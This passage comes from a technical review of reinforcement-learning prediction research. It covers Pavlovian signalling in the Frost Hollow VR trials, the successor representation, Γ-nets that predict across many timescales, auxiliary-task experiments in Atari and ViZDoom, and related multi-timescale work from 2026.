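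Their evidence from people is mainly about displaying predictions. They report that participants in earlier studies consistently distrusted machines that acted on hidden predictions, and they cite work by Ann Edwards and colleagues in which people could understand and use the predictions once they saw them. People also did better in a 2019 virtual-reality foraging task when sounds conveyed the machine's predictions of the value of objects. Kearney and colleagues conclude that success in such partnerships depends on making the agent's "internal, introspective signals" public. But the signals in these examples were predictions about motors, objects or the user. The examples support telling someone that a collision is likely, but they don't show whether it helps to say how often such warnings have been wrong.

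### The Frost Hollow trials

In *The Frost Hollow Experiments*, Pilarski, Butcher and colleagues (2022) made a broader case for machines that share predictions with a partner. A machine can track things that a person cannot sense or does not want to calculate, but it needs a way to communicate them. They proposed "Pavlovian signalling", in which a fixed rule turns a learned prediction into a simple signal, such as a vibration whenever the prediction passes a threshold. The signal has a definite meaning for the sender, and the receiver learns what to do with it. Pilarski and colleagues see this as a step between signals designed entirely by hand and communication that both partners learn. They also think communication grows out of a relationship that the partners build by interacting.

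They tested the idea with pairs of learning programs and with one person. Brenneis, Butcher and colleagues (2021) reported the test with a person in *Assessing Human Interaction in Virtual Reality With Continually Learning Prediction Agents*. The participant stood in a warm spot in a virtual winter landscape to collect heat, and had to step away whenever a cold wind blew, about every 20 seconds. Filling the heat gauge took nearly 27 seconds, so the participant had to dodge at least one gust to score a point. An assistant learned to predict the wind with a GVF and vibrated a hand controller when its prediction passed a threshold. The participant completed 90 five-minute trials, a third of them without the assistant. In each of the others, the assistant started learning from nothing.

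Two versions of the assistant differed only in how they represented the time since the last gust. One divided it into half-second intervals, and the other used intervals that grew longer as time passed. The half-second version could eventually make more accurate predictions, but it learned more slowly. When the wind blew regularly, the half-second version needed six or seven gusts before its warnings reliably left enough time to step away, while the other needed only two.

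Neither version significantly raised the number of points. With fixed intervals, the wind hit the participant less often with either assistant. With random intervals, only the faster learner reduced the hits. The participant usually waited for the faster learner's signal before moving, but often left before the slower one's. "With trust in my agent, I can let [my] mind wander," the participant wrote. Brenneis and colleagues suggested that trust depended more on early usefulness than on eventual accuracy. The evidence for this is thin, because pandemic restrictions limited the study to one participant, who was a member of the study team and knew how the assistants worked.

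The vibration did not indicate reliability, so the participant had to judge it from experience. When one assistant's warnings came too late, the participant used them mainly to check a mental count. Early in a trial, a lack of vibration could mean either that no wind was due or that the assistant had not yet learned to predict the wind. A visit count could have distinguished these cases, and a second signal could have shown the participant that the assistant was still learning. Brenneis and colleagues tried neither. For a larger study, they recommended more participants, direct measures of trust, and a comparison with an assistant trained in advance.

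## Experiments on predicting many timescales with one estimator

A robot that predicts the same signal at several timescales normally needs a separate GVF for each timescale. For the Critterbot, a fifth timescale would have meant another 540 GVFs. The designer also has to pick the timescales in advance. In *Gamma-Nets* (2020), Sherstan, Dohare, Pilarski and colleagues give the example of an agent that drives a car and predicts its risk of collision. How far ahead it needs to look depends on its speed, and an engineer may not know beforehand which timescales will matter. Their solution was the Γ-net, a single estimator that takes the timescale as an input.

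### Sharing knowledge across signals

Sherstan, Machado and Pilarski had already made new signals easier to learn in their 2018 work by using the successor representation (SR), which Peter Dayan introduced in 1993. For a given policy and discount, the SR lists how many times the agent is expected to visit each state, counting later visits less. To predict a signal, the agent multiplies each expected count by the signal's average value in that state and adds up the results.

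Suppose γ is 0.9 and a robot's expected counts are 4 for smooth floor and 6 for carpet. If its motors draw 2 amps on smooth floor and 3 on carpet, the prediction is 4 × 2 + 6 × 3 = 26. To predict wheel noise, the robot could use the same counts and would only have to learn how noisy each surface is.

Sherstan describes two tests in his dissertation. In a grid world with 50 artificial signals, the agent began learning to predict a new signal every 50 episodes. At γ = 0.9, predictions that used the SR had lower error than directly learned ones for at least 45 of the 50 signals, whatever the step size. On a robot arm, the team added predictions of the current, position and speed of two joints one at a time during a 12-minute recording. Most of these predictions also had lower error with the SR, but the team used only one recording and one order of signals.

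The SR takes a lot of memory. With the arm's 2,049 features, it has about 4.2 million weights, as many as 2,049 separate GVFs would have. It also works for only one discount, so each new timescale requires a new SR.

### How a Γ-net learns

A Γ-net shares what it learns across timescales. Its estimate V(S, γ) depends on both the state and the discount. After each transition, the agent picks a set of discounts and calculates a TD error for each discount γₖ in the set:

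δₖ = C + γₖV(S′, γₖ) − V(S, γₖ)

It then adds up the corrections from all these errors and updates its weights. This takes more computation but no more experience, because the reading C and the states S and S′ are the same for every discount.

When the robot in the earlier example predicted a steady 2 amps and measured 3, its TD error for γ = 0.9 was 1. For γ = 0.5, its estimates for both states would be 4, and the error would also be 3 + 0.5 × 4 − 4 = 1. One reading corrects both predictions, and because all timescales share the same weights, it also shifts the estimates for discounts between 0.5 and 0.9.

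The agent has to choose its training discounts with some care. Drawing γ uniformly between 0 and 0.99 would make about 91 per cent of its timescales shorter than 10 steps, while drawing the timescale τ uniformly between 1 and 100 would make only about 9 per cent that short. Sherstan and colleagues drew some discounts uniformly in γ and others uniformly in τ, and always included the two extremes.

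They also gave the network both γ and τ as inputs. Timescales of 50 and 100 steps correspond to discounts of 0.98 and 0.99, which are hard to tell apart. Timescales of 1 and 2 steps are close together on the τ scale, but their discounts are 0 and 0.5.

Predictions grow with their timescale, and so do their errors. If the signal is a steady 2 amps, a 10 per cent error is 0.2 at a timescale of one step and 20 at 100 steps. Without some adjustment, the longest timescales could dominate the updates to the shared weights. Sherstan and colleagues therefore multiplied each TD error by 1 − γ, which is the same as dividing it by the timescale, τ.

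### A square wave and a wire maze

The simplest test signal switched between −1 and 1 in a cycle of 100 timesteps. Each version of the Γ-net had 100 runs of 50,000 timesteps. The version given both γ and τ had lower errors at every timescale tested than versions given only one. Drawing training timescales from both the γ and τ scales also worked well across the range. Scaling the errors improved short predictions but made long ones worse. These runs informed the design, but they compared Γ-nets only with each other, not with separate estimators for each timescale.

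The robot arm provided that comparison. A person used a joystick to move a rod around the inside of a wire maze, completing about 50 circuits in 12 minutes. The Γ-net learned to predict the speed of the shoulder joint from the positions of the shoulder and elbow, using 32 timescales at every timestep. Separate predictors with the same settings each learned a single timescale. Sherstan and colleagues then added up the absolute errors over the whole recording:

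| Timescale | Γ-net | Fixed predictor |
|---|---|---|
| 10 timesteps (0.33 seconds) | 1025 | 1124 |
| 30 timesteps (1 second) | 602 | 822 |
| 60 timesteps (2 seconds) | 379 | 440 |
| 100 timesteps (3.3 seconds) | 273 | 253 |

The Γ-net's error was between 9 and 27 per cent lower than the fixed predictors' at the three shorter timescales and 8 per cent higher at the longest. The researchers trained and scored both kinds of predictor on the same recording, so the errors do not measure how well either would predict a new circuit. The Γ-net also made 32 corrections per timestep, while each fixed predictor made one, which may explain part of its advantage.

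### Predicting rewards in Atari games

The largest test used Atari video games, with the game's reward as the cumulant. The Γ-net learned to predict the rewards of Rainbow, an already trained learning program, without affecting how it played. For the main game, Centipede, the researchers saved 269 positions, ran 1,000 continuations from each one to the end of the game, and used the average return from each position as the correct answer. They compared the Γ-net with nine networks of the same design, each trained on a single timescale between 1 and 100 steps.

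While tuning the networks, Sherstan and colleagues noticed that some achieved the lowest squared error by always outputting the average return. Such a network is useless for telling one situation from another, much like the one-feature touch predictor that Kearney, Koop and Pilarski later built in Minecraft. Sherstan and colleagues therefore considered only networks whose outputs correlated positively with the true returns.

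They concluded that a Γ-net can predict arbitrary timescales with "only a small cost in accuracy" compared with fixed estimators, but another of their results weakens the case for using one. For timescales between those of the fixed networks, they took a weighted average of the two nearest networks' outputs, combining those for 60 and 80 steps, for example, to predict at 70. These averages were more accurate than the Γ-net, even though the Γ-net had trained on timescales throughout the range.

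An engineer who does not know which timescales will matter could therefore train several fixed predictors and interpolate between them. Either method requires choosing the longest timescale. The Γ-net is still more compact, since it used one network instead of nine. Sherstan and colleagues did not test whether interpolation would still perform better with fewer fixed predictors, or with nine outputs on one shared network.

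They originally planned to use Γ-nets to supply predictions as features for an agent's policy, but they came to think it would be better to give the policy predictions at several fixed timescales and let it learn what it needed from them. They added that a Γ-net might do the same job with fewer weights.

Querying any timescale is more clearly useful for building other kinds of prediction. If an agent subtracts its prediction for γ = 0.9 from its prediction for γ = 0.967, the result gives no weight to the next reading and the most weight to the reading 17 steps ahead. But a Γ-net works only with constant discounts, so it cannot learn a GVF whose γ drops to 0 when a bump sensor fires.

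A Γ-net also does not indicate how reliable each prediction is. If a car's software queried a Γ-net about collisions over the next two seconds and the next ten, it would get two numbers even on a kind of road it had never encountered. A Γ-net trained on timescales of up to 100 steps would also output a number for 500. Additional estimators would have to provide measures of certainty.

The direct method for estimating variance looks well suited to Γ-nets because it uses a squared TD error and a discount of γ², and a Γ-net already calculates a TD error for every discount it trains on. A second Γ-net could in principle learn the variance of the return at each timescale. Sherstan led both projects but did not report combining them.

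### Training better features

A prediction can help an agent even if the agent never uses it. In a deep neural network, the early layers turn an image into features, and the policy chooses actions from those features. If the network is also trained to predict something from the same features, that training may improve them. Researchers call such a prediction an auxiliary task.

In 2019, William Fedus and colleagues used one network with several outputs, or heads, each predicting reward at its own fixed discount. According to Sherstan, the extra heads clearly improved play in some Atari games and harmed it in others. Fedus and colleagues also combined the heads to approximate hyperbolic discounting, in which the weight on a reward falls quickly at first and then more slowly.

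Sherstan and Jesse Farebrother, then an undergraduate, used a Γ-net as the auxiliary task instead. They added it to DQN, a well-known game-playing program from 2015, and trained both versions for 200 million frames with 10 random seeds. These are the mean scores over the last 100 training episodes, with the standard deviation between runs in brackets:

| Game | DQN | DQN with Γ-net |
|---|---|---|
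| Space Invaders | 1003 (99) | 1710 (208) |
| Seaquest | 2304 (784) | 4047 (1617) |
| Breakout | 115 (27) | 124 (30) |
| Centipede | 3400 (203) | 3673 (168) |
| Asterix | 2532 (234) | 2961 (298) |

The mean rose in all five games. The increase is nearly ten times its standard error in Space Invaders and between three and four times in Seaquest, Centipede and Asterix. In Breakout it is less than one standard error, so it could easily be chance. Sherstan had used Space Invaders to tune the weight of the auxiliary error relative to DQN's own, which probably inflated the result for that game.

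The experiment did not compare the Γ-net with fixed heads or with a single extra prediction. It therefore shows that adding a Γ-net helped DQN, but not that the range of timescales was the reason.

Sherstan examined timescale more directly in a 2020 workshop paper with Kartal, Hernandez-Leal and Taylor. They expected auxiliary predictions over longer timescales to help more, because a policy for earning distant rewards should need similar features. Their agents played three scenarios in ViZDoom, a research platform based on the shooting game Doom, and predicted every pixel of the screen with γ set to 0, 0.5 or 0.9. With γ = 0, the network only had to reproduce the current image.

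Predicting ahead beat reproducing the image in two of the three scenarios, but the researchers found no clear relation between timescale and performance. They tested only a narrow range, however, which did not include the timescales at which they expected the most benefit. The longest prediction had a timescale of 10 steps, while the policy's discount of 0.99 corresponds to 100.

The auxiliary tasks had a more obvious effect on robustness. The agents normally learned from sequences of 128 steps. When the researchers cut this to 8, learning broke down. Adding the pixel predictions restored it, even though some were poor. Sherstan showed one pixel for which the network output a constant.

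Performance also depended on the weight of the auxiliary error, and the best weight differed between scenarios. The Atari experiment used one weight for all five games, so its results may understate how well a Γ-net could perform in the four games for which the weight was not tuned.

### Later work on multiple timescales

*Compositional Planning with Jumpy World Models* (Farebrother, Pirotta and colleagues, 2026) uses the discount as an input to a different kind of predictor. Its model generates states that an agent might reach under a given policy, whereas a GVF gives the expected sum of one signal. The network receives γ, 1 − γ and the logarithm of τ, which made it more sensitive to the discount. Sherstan and colleagues had given their networks two forms of the timescale for much the same reason. Despite the personal connection, the 2026 paper does not cite Sherstan's work. It draws on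 earlier generative models of future states by Janner and colleagues and Thakoor and colleagues.

Farebrother and colleagues used this model to choose sequences of ready-made policies, which raised the success rate of the best policy from 42 to 79 per cent in the largest of their simulated mazes. They also trained the model to keep its predictions consistent across timescales, which reduced error at a timescale of 200 steps by up to 28 per cent. This barely improved planning, because the planner relied on timescales of 50 to 100 steps, where the predictions were already good enough.

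Machado, who worked with Sherstan on the 2016 paper and the SR, later joined Dutenhefner, Shehmar and colleagues (2026) on *Learning Multiple Timescales for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*. They built an estimator that takes as input k, the number of timesteps each learning update jumps over. Discounting makes states far from a goal look almost equally good, so errors in the estimates hide the differences between them. A large k restores those differences but blurs the ones between nearby states.

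Training one policy on several values of k raised average success on a set of simulated movement and manipulation tasks by 7 percentage points over the best method with a single k. Dutenhefner and colleagues built mainly on HIQL and OTA, two recent methods for reaching goals. Their method and Γ-nets both draw on the 2015 work of Tom Schaul and colleagues on value functions that take a goal as input. But k and γ have different roles, and Dutenhefner and colleagues cite evidence from OTA's developers that adjusting the discount alone does not produce the same gains.

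Other researchers have kept to fixed sets of discounts. *Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026) approximates more general forms of discounting with a weighted sum over such a set, as Fedus and colleagues did. In *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, Samiei, Precup and Masset (2026) train a separate learner for each discount and a small network that sets each learner's weight in each state. They cite Fedus and colleagues but not Γ-nets.

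In their grid worlds, timescales of 16 to 32 steps worked best for gathering scattered items, and 128 steps worked best when a large prize disappeared after a time limit. The weighting network did not reliably find the best timescale. In the task with the time limit, it favoured a suitable discount in four runs and a poorer one in five. A Γ-net takes the discount as an input, but the network in *AdaGamma* (2026) takes the state as input and outputs a discount between 0.9 and 0.999. Both the weighting network and AdaGamma are meant to select a useful timescale, whereas whoever queries a Γ-net must choose it.

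Neuroscientists proposed learning at parallel timescales before Γ-nets existed. Kurth-Nelson and Redish (2009), in *Temporal-Difference Reinforcement Learning with Distributed Representations*, modelled the brain as many "micro-agents", each with its own discount, and showed that together they produce hyperbolic discounting. Later recordings from rats are broadly consistent with this model. Mohebi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Dopamine transients follow a striatal gradient of reward time horizons*, found that dopamine signals in different parts of the striatum, a region deep in the brain, carry prediction errors over different time horizons. Samiei and colleagues cite two studies from 2025 as evidence that individual dopamine neurons also differ in timescale. A brain organised this way is more like a set of fixed predictors than a Γ-net, because each region or neuron has its own timescale.
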